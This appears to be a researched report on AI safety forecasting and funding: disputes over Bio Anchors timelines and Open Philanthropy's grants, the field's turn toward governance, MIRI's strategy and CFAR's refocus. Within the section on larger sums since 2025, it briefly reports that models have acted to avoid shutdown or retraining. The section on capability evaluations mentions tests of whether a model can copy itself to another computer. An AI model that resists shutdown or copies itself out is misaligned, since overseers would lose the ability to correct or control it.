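Alexander replies in effect that the extreme anchors didn't matter, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Keeping only the anchor that assumes a brain-sized network and a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. He adds that the shortest horizon now looks wrong, because the evaluation group METR has found that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and these systems are not AGI. He admits that the average may have come out well by luck.

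David Schneider-Joseph found a problem with the more plausible anchors too, which Alexander reported in *Open Thread 422* (2026). Cotra needed to know how efficiently the algorithms of 2020 used computation compared with the brain. She estimated this partly by comparing other inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, despite enormous algorithmic progress in between, so her estimate contained little information about the algorithms of 2020.

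The evidence now supports the model's projections of effective compute much more strongly than its biological estimates of the compute required. Some forecasters reached that conclusion early. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, praised Cotra's framework and kept its basic structure, but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates of how much compute AGI would need.

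## How timeline forecasts affected where the money went

Even if Cotra's forecast was wrong about the date, it may not have misdirected any grants. A funder whose median estimate is 2050 can still spend most of its money on the chance that AI arrives much sooner, and people close to Open Philanthropy say it did roughly that. Eliezer Yudkowsky believes the late median determined where the money went, at least until ChatGPT was released. The dispute is hard to settle because Open Philanthropy published most of the grants it made but not the applications it refused.

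### What Open Philanthropy spent

By May 2025 the programme that Dewey once ran had made more than 320 grants worth over $450 million, or about $45 million a year since 2015. Spending was uneven because a few large grants dominated some years, including $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and $55 million in 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an outside analysis of 107 grants, found that the annual total rose by about $9 million a year after inflation, and projected $105 million for 2025. The projection is rough because the straight line fitted to the data accounted for only 40% of the variation between years.

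The published grants have also become a less complete record. In 2024, about 15% of the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed across all its causes came from donors other than Good Ventures, its main funder. Open Philanthropy's database generally leaves out those donors' grants, according to *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, a review by the organization's chief executive (Berger, 2025).

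The growth in spending is poor evidence of how timelines affected funding. Spending kept growing after 2020, when most people associated Open Philanthropy with a median forecast of 2050, so a late median didn't prevent the growth. Shorter timelines may not have caused it either, because the founders of Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, want to give away their fortune within their lifetimes and would have to increase their giving at some point whatever they expected from AI.

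When Open Philanthropy tied its grants to a timeline, it usually used the 20-year window that Karnofsky chose in 2016. Dewey used the same window to judge individual grants. In 2025, Berger quoted Karnofsky's estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within that window and called it very prescient. Yudkowsky thinks public statements like that one were part of the problem.

### Yudkowsky's charge

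In December 2025, Yudkowsky asked insiders to correct an account of Open Philanthropy that he had been giving in private. He believed that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists at Oxford had expected AGI to be 30 or more years away and had put the risk of ruin at 10% or less. He thought these beliefs had determined where the funding went, and that Open Philanthropy had promoted them in public at the expense of views he considered better.

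Yudkowsky's example of a bad timeline was Bio Anchors. His example of a bad risk estimate was a report by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith split the path to catastrophe into stages and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5%. Yudkowsky thinks this method makes almost anything look unlikely, because people hesitate to give any stage a very high probability. Six stages at 60% each give about 5%, while six at 90% give 53%.

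He also recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that these two reports represented the organization's view, and that MIRI should address the reports' premises if it wanted money. This is the most direct evidence for the charge, though it is one side's memory of a conversation.

Yudkowsky wanted evidence that people with shorter timelines or greater fears had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. He didn't count letting dissenters speak or conceding a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. He compared that concession to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that it will go down as early as next week. He excluded anything after November 2022 because ChatGPT had changed which opinions lowered people's status. He suspected that Open Philanthropy had arrived at whatever views would balance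 the reactions of the people it cared about.

### Acting on the early case

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had worked at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy, accepted much of the description. He wrote that if he had to attribute a single view to Open Philanthropy around 2020, it would be a median timeline of about 30 years and roughly a 10% chance of ruin. But he didn't think this had made much difference to its technical grants. He argued that people almost always prefer to act on the cases where AI comes sooner and is more dangerous, because those are easier to influence.

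Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, another grantee, went further and said he thought most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had been aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described. He added that many of the staff had personally expected AI within 30 years and put the risk above 10%. He thought they would have made very different grants if they had acted only on the assumption that AI was more than 30 years away and probably safe. He cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement about priorities and acknowledged that he had backed up only some of his claims.

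The numbers in Bio Anchors show that this reasoning can work. The model gave an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Suppose a grant does *k* times as much good if AI arrives by then as it does if AI arrives later. The early case then supplies this share of the grant's expected value:

0.18*k* / (0.18*k* + 0.82)

The share is 18% if *k* is 1, 50% if *k* is about 4.6, and 69% if *k* is 10. A funder that fully accepted Cotra's forecast could therefore reasonably choose most of its grants for the years before 2036. The calculation doesn't use the median, but its result depends heavily on *k*, which is a guess. Forethought's later work suggests that *k* is lower for funders than for experienced researchers when AGI is only a couple of years away, because money takes time to spend well, though this matters less for a window of 15 or 20 years.

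For technical research, the insiders' account is plausible even if Yudkowsky is right about the median. But his complaint went beyond technical research. A funder whose median forecast was 2030 might have paid for loud public warnings, or for groups that respectable scientists avoided. Shah said he knew nothing about Open Philanthropy's willingness to fund such work, and didn't recall many projects in 2020 that were ready for funding.

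Yudkowsky also thought the early-AI grants themselves did harm. He argued that if a funder thinks AI is distant and probably safe but offers to pay for papers just in case, applicants will learn what it wants to hear. Shah replied that Open Philanthropy had tried hard to avoid this. He had been frustrated when one of its staff refused to tell him their opinion for fear that grantees would adopt it. He accepted that some researchers may have conformed anyway.

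Yudkowsky's example of conformity was a group of superforecasters, people with strong records on general forecasting questions, who had badly underestimated AI. In 2022 they predicted that the largest training run would cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million even in 2050, whereas Bio Anchors had predicted $1 billion by 2025. The example was weak because, as one participant pointed out, forecasters who wanted to please Open Philanthropy would have given much higher numbers. Yudkowsky conceded that the superforecasters might simply have been bad at forecasting AI.

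### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky, who oversaw the AI grants from 2016 to 2022, replied with probabilities he had published in November 2021 and had broadly held for several years by then. He gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2060, two in three by 2100 and at least 10% by 2036. His median was later than Cotra's, which fits Yudkowsky's recollection that the leaders who disagreed with her mostly expected AI later. By December 2025, Karnofsky thought transformative AI was more likely than not by about 2031, and he accepted that his old view might count as a bad forecast.

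He disputed that it had led to bad decisions. A trader can decide whether to buy a stock, and how to limit the risk, without working out a full distribution over its future price. Similarly, he wrote, a 10–50% chance by 2036 was already enough to justify urgent action. He said he had spent significant time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten, five or three years, and checking that it was doing the most important of those things.

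Karnofsky also thought that following the advice of people with shorter timelines would often have been worse. Many of them had wanted more money for alignment research and less for policy, and some had wanted Open Philanthropy to try to maximise the amount it gave away. Later events support his view on policy, at least, since MIRI and the *AI 2027* group now put much of their hope in governments. But he was defending his own decisions, and his account would be stronger if he named grants that came out of the three-year and five-year exercises.

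### Timelines kept private

Other replies described what people near Open Philanthropy had believed but not published. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Yudkowsky posted the same challenge, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill recalled a "Great AI Timelines Scare" in 2017. A couple of leading safety researchers had begun arguing, mainly because of scaling, that AGI might be five years away, and DeepMind's Go programs had also alarmed people. As he remembered it, many others, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, expected AGI in 10 to 20 years.

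In 2017 Toby Ord asked staff at the Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probabilities for when AGI would arrive, without seeing one another's answers. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. This is good evidence against the claim that Oxford effective altruists all expected AGI to be 30 years away, though MacAskill said his own timelines at the time had been wrong. It is weaker evidence about how forecasts affected funding, because the institute received grants from Open Philanthropy and didn't decide who got them.

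Another participant described a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy on AI or whom it regarded as senior advisers. The hosts took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that speaking openly would convince other people that AI was worth getting into, but not that it was dangerous. The participant thought this secrecy had significantly affected how Open Philanthropy presented its beliefs.

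This account is one person's memory and includes no names, but it fits MacAskill's recollection. If it is accurate, it supports both sides of the argument. Advisers who took short timelines seriously were in a position to influence grants, which counts against the claim that only the late median forecast had influence. But the public saw a forecast of about 2050 and didn't hear from the people who disagreed with it. Someone in the discussion wished that people in this position would publish a hash of their beliefs, a string of characters that would hide what they had written but let them prove it later.

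Open Philanthropy was also slow to publish its own forecast of a shorter timeline. Davidson's model, with a median of 2043, came out two months after ChatGPT. An engineer who worked on it said the basic model and argument had existed since December 2021 and the report was essentially finished well before ChatGPT. Shah doubted that anyone had held it back, since Open Philanthropy's big reports normally went through a long expert review. Either way, the report came out too late to pass Yudkowsky's test of public promotion.

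### What would settle the question

The list of grants doesn't show whether timeline forecasts affected where the money went, because many grants make sense whether AGI is expected early or late. Dewey had defended funding PhD students as a plan for AGI arriving early, but someone who expected it in 2050 would probably have funded them too.

If Karnofsky's planning exercises produced dated memos that recommended particular grants, those memos would show whether the early scenarios had real influence. Rejected applications would be even better evidence, especially pairs of proposals of similar quality where one assumed AGI within ten years and the other didn't. Open Philanthropy has published neither its planning memos nor its rejections, so outsiders have to rely on what people remember.

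MIRI's funding is the best-documented case, and timelines don't explain it well. A participant in the December discussion said Open Philanthropy had considered between $500,000 and $1.5 million for an early MIRI grant, and had chosen the lowest figure because of the signal a larger grant would send. The same person had heard a rumour that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that Open Philanthropy feared for its credibility. That would be a reason to keep MIRI at a distance regardless of timelines. Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI then grew to more than $4 million a year by 2020, when Cotra circulated her draft. A belief that AI was distant may have kept the grants smaller, but Open Philanthropy continued to fund MIRI.

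Recent rejections would be harder to interpret, because a good proposal can fail for reasons unrelated to any forecast. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, a discussion Muehlhauser started, one commenter argued that applicants should ask what Good Ventures was willing to fund, because Open Philanthropy might think highly of a project that Good Ventures, its main donor, wouldn't support. Coefficient Giving now tells other donors that it can typically offer them grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety, partly because Good Ventures is not well placed to support some groups and areas.

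### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Two funders offered money to anyone who could show that the funders' own forecasts were wrong. One was the FTX Future Fund, a foundation financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which announced prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million in September 2022. The fund estimated a 20% chance that AGI would be developed by 2043, and it offered to pay for arguments that moved its estimates far enough in either direction. FTX went bankrupt that November, before the deadline for entries.

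Open Philanthropy ran its own, smaller contest in 2023. It asked how likely AGI was by 2043, and how likely a catastrophic loss of control would be if AGI arrived by 2070. Open Philanthropy divided $225,000 in prizes among six essays, according to *Announcing the winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

Yudkowsky said that all the money went to arguments for longer timelines and lower risk. He was essentially right, and no prize went to a case for earlier AGI. One of the two first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued from interest rates. People who expect to be far richer or dead soon have little reason to save, so widespread belief in imminent transformative AI should raise rates. Rates were low, so investors evidently didn't expect it within 30 years. Quintin Pope won the other first prize for arguing that human evolution gives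 no reason to expect an AI's abilities to suddenly outpace its alignment. Three of the other winning entries argued, respectively, that deceptive AI was unlikely, that AI trained to imitate people was probably safe, and that a proper treatment of uncertainty made low-risk futures more common. The sixth entry, which estimated the risk from comparisons with past events, was the least one-sided.

It is less clear what this shows about Open Philanthropy. One of its staff said the judges had wanted the best challenges to its worldview, so it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than it was. Open Philanthropy was more worried than most people, so this explanation makes sense if it saw itself that way. Yudkowsky argued that an institution likes to seem daring but rewards only the criticism that pulls it back toward respectable opinion. Another participant replied that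 one could just as easily predict the opposite, because a funder might want critics more extreme than itself to look moderate by comparison.

The full set of entries would show whether the judges passed over strong arguments for short timelines or received few of them. The contest also took place after ChatGPT's release, so by Yudkowsky's own rule it is weak evidence about the earlier period.

It probably had little effect on grants. The same staff member said the entries together hadn't changed Open Philanthropy's views much. The effect on its reputation may have been greater. One reader complained that the announcement made it look as if it was becoming less worried just as the problem had become urgent.

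### Larger sums since 2025

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend roughly $40 million on them, nearly as much as its AI programme had averaged per year. It had separate open calls for AI governance work and for projects to bring more people into the field. The year before, it had spent about $25 million on better tests of what AI agents can do. Governments and AI companies were already using some of these tests to measure whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or create pandemics.

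Berger justified the focus on AI by what existing models were doing, though these grants also make sense for someone who expects AGI soon. New tests became obsolete shortly after release, models had sometimes acted to avoid being shut down or retrained, and OpenAI and Anthropic said their models were getting close to being able to help someone design a biological weapon. Someone who still expected transformative AI in 2050 could also have found this alarming.

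Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) reported that it had directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50% above the previous year, and planned to keep growing in 2026. That total covers every cause, from malaria to farm animals, so the increase doesn't show that the funder was responding to AI.

Coefficient Giving's main stated aim in AI safety is to bring in other donors. It argues that total funding is still too low and that this is a uniquely high-impact moment for new funders. Its *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* also argues that companies have comparatively weak commercial incentives to invest in safety, a reason that would hold on any timeline. If new donors do join, the field will also depend less on any one funder's forecast. Yudkowsky's charge mattered because so much of the field's money came through a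 single organisation, and a group that disagreed with its median forecast had few other places to apply.

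## The turn from technical research toward governance after 2022

The share of people in AI safety who work on something other than technical research rose from about a quarter in 2022 to nearly half in 2025, according to the rough counts in McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). These people work on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that determine how companies build and use AI, and on related tasks such as campaigning and forecasting.

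The field turned toward governance partly because many people in it became less hopeful that technical research would finish before AGI arrived, and more hopeful that governments would act. ChatGPT contributed to both changes, so it is hard to tell from their timing how much each one mattered.

### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. Microsoft, Google and Anthropic released competing products, and people came to see short timelines as more likely, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

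Eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI company to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the companies did not agree quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. The letter also asked for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, legal liability for harm, and public money for technical safety research. It has more than 31,000 signatures.

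In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported more than 350 signatories. The statement included no proposals for reducing the risk, which probably made it easier to sign.

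Neither document gave a date for AGI, so someone who expected it in 2060 could have signed both. The pause letter based its argument on what existing systems could already do and on a race between companies that it described as out of control.

The British government responded quickly. In June 2023 its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology employed one full-time researcher on the most advanced AI, who had three years of experience. By the end of October the new Frontier AI Taskforce had a team with 150 years of combined experience, according to the department's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023). Several large companies had promised the team early access to their models. Hiring was the hardest part, because the companies paid far more than the government could.

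On 1 and 2 November 2023, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised joint research and further summits but did not commit to binding rules. Perrigo (2023) reported in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced early access to AI models for governments but had given few details.

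Sunak also turned the Taskforce into a lasting body, the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own institute within its standards agency. In the foreword to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the minister in charge, Michelle Donelan, called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment for humanity". She didn't mention any forecast of AGI. On her account, ChatGPT surprised the government and prompted it to act.

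A year earlier, Campos had advised people with short timelines to focus on the companies, because national policy would probably be too slow. The British example weakens that advice a little. Once ministers were interested, a government could hire a team and negotiate access to models within months, although passing laws takes longer.

### MIRI gives two reasons

MIRI has given the fullest explanation of why a research organisation made the turn. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on. MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep reckless actors from getting it. Failing that, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project,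 or the whole field, later.

MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. Its closed research programme had failed, and it thought most other researchers were avoiding the hardest parts of the problem. Then GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected. MIRI already had short timelines, but the new models made these staff think it more plausible that people could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithms.

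MIRI had also gained some hope in governments. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and his article was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. Many readers who knew little about AI reacted more reasonably than MIRI had expected. Later that year, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened a US Senate forum by asking attendees for their probability of doom, while other senators listened and their staff took notes. MIRI wrote that it wouldn't have predicted this at the start of the year. It still thought policy work was very unlikely to prevent a catastrophe, but chose it because every other plan seemed even less likely to work.

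An organisation that reasons this way compares two small chances of success, and a change in either can alter its choice. MIRI published no such estimates, but suppose, for illustration, that it had once given research a 5% chance of success and policy 1%. If only the chance for research fell, to 2%, or only the chance for policy rose, to 3%, research would still be the better choice. Policy would be better if both changed. With some other starting numbers, one change would be enough.

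MIRI's history suggests that losing hope in technical research wasn't enough by itself to turn it toward governance. It had lost hope in its main research programme by the end of 2020, but it spent 2021 and 2022 looking for more promising plans, talking with other researchers, supporting some smaller projects and writing up its views. Bourgon wrote that until recently MIRI had put much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement, despite poor technical progress, because an agreement looked so difficult. It turned to policy only after ChatGPT had made the public and politicians pay attention to AI.

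Hope in governments probably wouldn't have been enough to cause the turn toward governance either. In the discussion below Bourgon's post, someone replying on MIRI's behalf wrote that they would be much less keen on government intervention if they didn't believe that nobody would solve alignment in time. Statements like this about what would have happened otherwise are rare, though this is one person's view.

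It is harder to tell how much of that premise came from short timelines, but MIRI did publish some estimates. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of its researchers estimated how many years away AGI was. The median answer was 9 years, or about 2032, and the mean was 14.6. Most answers were under ten years, but one answer of 52 raised the mean.

MIRI took the poll after the turn toward governance had begun, and gave no earlier result for comparison. In 2017 its research staff collectively thought there was a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by 2035, so their median estimate had probably become earlier by the time of the poll. But it may have shifted by only a few years, and may have done so well before 2023.

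Timelines mattered less to Soares and Yudkowsky. They thought people shouldn't attempt alignment until they had found a way to become smarter, for example by copying human minds into computers. Someone who believes this has reason to want a long halt even if AGI is thirty years away.

Money is a poor explanation for MIRI's turn toward governance. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024, and had enough in reserve for about two more years. The turn also put its funding at risk, because MIRI didn't know whether the donors who had paid for alignment research would pay for campaigning. It warned that it might have to scale back drastically if they didn't.

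### A dissent in the footnotes

Bourgon's post included an objection from a colleague, Lisa Thiergart. She agreed that MIRI could help with a short push for regulation, but thought research was its greater advantage in the medium and long term. She wanted MIRI to hire more people to do experiments.

Thiergart also disagreed with MIRI about the audience. MIRI planned to put its arguments, many of them philosophical, to the general public. She thought MIRI could give scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies the strong technical arguments they lacked, ideally based on experiments. Regulators also needed to know what to measure, because a rule that restricts dangerous models can't work without a sound way to identify them. She thought developing one should be a priority for at least the next year or two. She expected more from persuading companies and building agreement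 among researchers than from regulation in the next one to three years.

Thiergart accepted most of MIRI's reasons for worrying but reached a different plan. They disagreed about what MIRI was good at and how fast governments would move. MIRI moved partway toward her position by setting up a Technical Governance Team, but kept to the more ambitious plan in its communications. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) described the objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

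### Did technical research shrink?

MIRI cut its alignment research. Later in 2024, a member of its communications team wrote that some of this research continued, "though much less than before". McAleese estimated the number of full-time workers across the whole field in 2022 and again in 2025.

| Type of work | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 | twofold |
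| Governance and other non-technical work | 100 | 500 | fivefold |

These figures show considerable growth in technical research and much faster growth in governance. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because McAleese found more organisations the second time, including some that had existed in 2022. He estimated from the newer data that technical staff had grown by about 21% a year and non-technical staff by roughly 30%. Over three years, these rates would multiply technical staff by about 1.8 and non-technical staff by about 2.2.

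Even those rates are unreliable. McAleese estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and assumed that each organisation had always been as big as it was in 2025. This method gives Google DeepMind 30 technical safety staff in 2010, the year it was founded. He accepted that the early totals were too high, which makes the growth look slower than it was.

In McAleese's lists, organisations that began their work in 2023 or later employ 243 of the 604 people in technical research and 195 of the 489 in the itemised list of non-technical work, which is 40% in both cases. New organisations therefore account for the same share of both kinds of work, and any faster growth in governance must have come from older organisations that expanded or that he missed in 2022. His lists can't show which. The number of researchers who describe their field as AI governance on Google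 Scholar rose from 45 to more than 300, but some of them may only have adopted a newly popular label.

Of the 195 people at newer non-technical organisations, 85 work in government, at the British institute, its American counterpart or the European Union's AI Office. Most of these governance jobs didn't exist before 2023, so they haven't simply replaced research posts that safety charities would otherwise have had.

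Grants tell a less comfortable story. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an outside count from October 2024, sorted Open Philanthropy's grants mostly by their titles. It gives these totals for technical safety grants, leaving out those for tests of what models can do:

| Year | Technical grants other than tests |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million |
| 2023 | $43.4 million |
| 2024 (projected) | $10.8 million |

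Excluding tests, Open Philanthropy's funding for technical safety fell by more than 80% between 2022 and 2024. By the time of the count, it had granted $28 million for technical safety in 2024, of which 68%, or about $19 million, went to tests. With that money included, the fall is much smaller, but technical funding was still well below its 2022 level.

Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have chosen this as part of a turn to policy. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants there, said the main constraint had been a shortage of staff able to assess them. When his colleagues looked for good projects they might be missing, they found surprisingly few that were ready for funding. At the time, he was hiring a new team and preparing an open call for proposals, on which Open Philanthropy expected to spend $40 million in 2025, which suggests it had not lost faith in technical research.

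The field's technical staff grew, probably more slowly than its governance staff, while its biggest funder gave less to most technical research for about two years. Technical safety may also have fallen behind AI development. One reader of McAleese's analysis estimated that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30–40% a year.

### Technical work that serves governance

Much of the new technical work consists of capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous. An evaluator might ask the model to find a security hole in a company's software, explain a step in making a biological weapon, or copy itself to another computer. Designing these tests requires technical skill, but the results are mainly useful to people deciding whether to release or regulate the model.

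In safety frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, companies connect the tests to decisions by promising stronger safeguards if a model reaches a dangerous threshold. Coefficient Giving calls this an "if-then structure" and lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, METR and the British government among those who developed it. People who expected very different timelines could support the same thresholds.

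METR, Apollo Research and the British institute are the organisations in McAleese's lists that specialise in evaluations. All three date from 2023, and together they employ about 100 technical staff. If these people count as governance staff because their work serves governance, governance becomes the larger part of the field, with 589 people to 504.

Other organisations have also combined technical research with governance. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that it would double its technical team to more than 30 and start a technical governance division. In 2026 one of the main machine learning conferences held its second workshop on technical governance research, and MIRI publicised the workshop.

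Evaluations are better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. If a model completes a harmful task in 1% of attempts, an evaluator who tries 20 times has only an 18% chance of seeing it succeed, while a criminal who tries 500 times will almost certainly succeed. The evaluator may also write worse instructions than the criminal, or lack a tool that someone invents a month later. The British government accepted this limitation from the beginning, and its institute would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for any company's decision to release one.

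Knowing about a danger also doesn't ensure that anyone will act on it. The person who counted Open Philanthropy's grants worried that the field would learn exactly when frightening AI systems appeared but not stop anyone from building them. Anthropic's experience with its promise to pause partly supports this worry.

### What governance work has achieved

Safety groups had their clearest influence on the British institute. By October 2023 the Taskforce had 11 partner organisations, including four that work on AI safety: the Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and ARC Evals, which later became METR. It had also recruited Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on AGI governance. The countries at the summit agreed to an international scientific report on advanced AI. The British government asked Bengio to chair the group writing it and planned for the institute to house the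 secretariat.

Open Philanthropy reported that organisations it funded had contributed to the summit and to President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. A funder has an interest in taking credit, but critics who disapproved of the safety field's influence in government also described it. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) argued that the Taskforce contained followers of effective altruism and risked serving private interests at the public's expense.

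In 2025, McAleese estimated that the institute had about 75 staff, more than any other organisation in his lists. It isn't a regulator, and in 2023 it depended on companies to share their models voluntarily. British policy later took a sharp turn, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), and the institute has since replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security". In the United States, President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the American institute survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

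Company safety frameworks may have had a more lasting effect, because legislators borrowed from them. GovAI credits the frameworks with this influence, and although it is part of the safety field and so not a neutral judge, the legislation does resemble them. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which Anthropic and others had already done voluntarily.

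The campaigners have drawn a large audience. MIRI's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list (MIRI, 2025). The same year, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports building it. About 134,000 people have signed the call, four times as many as signed the pause letter.

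Advocates of pausing or halting AI development have not got what they asked for. No leading company paused for six months in 2023, and by December 2026 the major powers had not agreed to halt frontier development. In October 2026 MIRI was still arguing that such a deal was possible, in a memo that collected statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures in favour of international governance. These statements show some willingness to talk but commit China to very little.

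MIRI's uncertainty about donors also turned out to be reasonable. Its 2025 fundraiser fell short of its $6 million target, though 195 new donors supplied 38% of the money it raised. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to make up the difference, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Those two gifts would fund MIRI for almost two years at the rate it had expected to spend in 2025.

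### Whether the turn cost too much research

Some readers of MIRI's announcement thought the organization was giving up too soon. One argued that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the core of alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless.

The reader compared MIRI's researchers to physicists of the late nineteenth century, who spent decades looking for the ether because they were sure absolute rest existed. Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the ideas behind special relativity but didn't reach the theory. Einstein then published it in the same year as several other discoveries. If alignment is like this, the field can look stuck until shortly before someone finds a solution, and it needs more people with unusual ideas. The reader thought a solution was possible within ten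 years, perhaps much sooner. The median estimate among MIRI's researchers was nine years until AGI, so the two sides disagreed mainly about how hard alignment was.

MIRI answered that research and policy weren't really rivals. It would keep funding some research, but it doubted alignment research would have time to succeed unless governments slowed AI down first. On this view, a successful policy campaign would help alignment researchers more than a few extra colleagues would. But if the campaign fails, MIRI will have given up research without getting more time for it.

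Another reader worried that MIRI might lose credibility if it told politicians that alignment was extremely hard and companies then appeared to make progress on it. Even if the progress wasn't real, people might stop listening to MIRI about every other danger. The person replying for MIRI said that MIRI's public case didn't rest on this claim alone, that it ought to say what it believed anyway, and that people *should* trust it less if it proved wrong about alignment.

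The numbers partly support MIRI's defenders. MIRI built its new teams largely by hiring and training new people, so it didn't have to move many mathematicians into lobbying. The field also had about 600 people in technical safety by 2025, so it could spare the ten or so whom McAleese lists for MIRI's research.

That reply is weaker for the kind of research the first reader had in mind. Most of the growth since 2022 has been in work on existing models. McAleese lists MIRI's technical work as closed in 2024, which isn't quite right, and the other groups he classifies under agent foundations have eight people in total.

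## Effective altruist organisations reorient toward AI, 2016–2026

Many people enter AI safety through organisations that were not founded to work on AI. Some organisations in or near effective altruism called themselves cause-neutral, meaning they would support whichever problem mattered most. Two of these, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, later made AI their main concern. 80,000 Hours cited short AGI timelines as a main reason, while CFAR announced its change without mentioning a date for AGI.

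### The Center for Applied Rationality chooses a cause

CFAR had taught reasoning techniques at residential workshops since 2012. In December 2016 Anna Salamon, one of its leaders, announced in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that CFAR's aim was now AI safety. She thought the field needed good thinking more than it needed supporters. CFAR would therefore teach thinking skills to the fairly small number of people working on existential risk and avoid campaigning for its own opinions about AI. It would also keep running general workshops, partly because it needed the fees.

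Salamon wrote that AGI would be enormously important if anyone ever invented it, but she did not say when she expected that to happen. Four months later, MIRI announced that its staff's timelines had shortened. People at CFAR may have been shortening their timelines too, but MIRI's announcement is no evidence that they were.

Some supporters who also worried about AI wanted CFAR to stay neutral, because a public focus on AI might put off people it could otherwise reach. Salamon replied in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* (2016) that CFAR would still give participants all the information they would want, including information its staff thought misleading. It would also introduce them to skilled thinkers of any opinion. She admitted handling things badly with two colleagues who had joined in 2012 to build a neutral organisation.

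One donor said he would probably stop giving. He argued that if CFAR's staff worked and socialised almost entirely with people worried about AI, they would be tempted to discover and teach only methods of reasoning that supported that worry. It is also hard to tell whether a programme has reduced AI risk, whereas someone who has spent ten years on nuclear proliferation without securing a warhead knows they are failing. He was happy for CFAR to run half its seminars for AI researchers, but not all of them. A supporter of the change answered that people plan together more easily when each knows the others are committed to the same goal.

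According to CFAR (2025), the organisation went quiet after 2020 and became active again in mid-2025. That December, in *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025), Salamon moved closer to the donor's view. She wrote that in the earlier years she had been constantly scared about AI and felt she was in an emergency. She had paid most attention to workshop guests who might do AI safety research, give money or organise other alumni, and had been too tired to care much about guests with skills that CFAR lacked.

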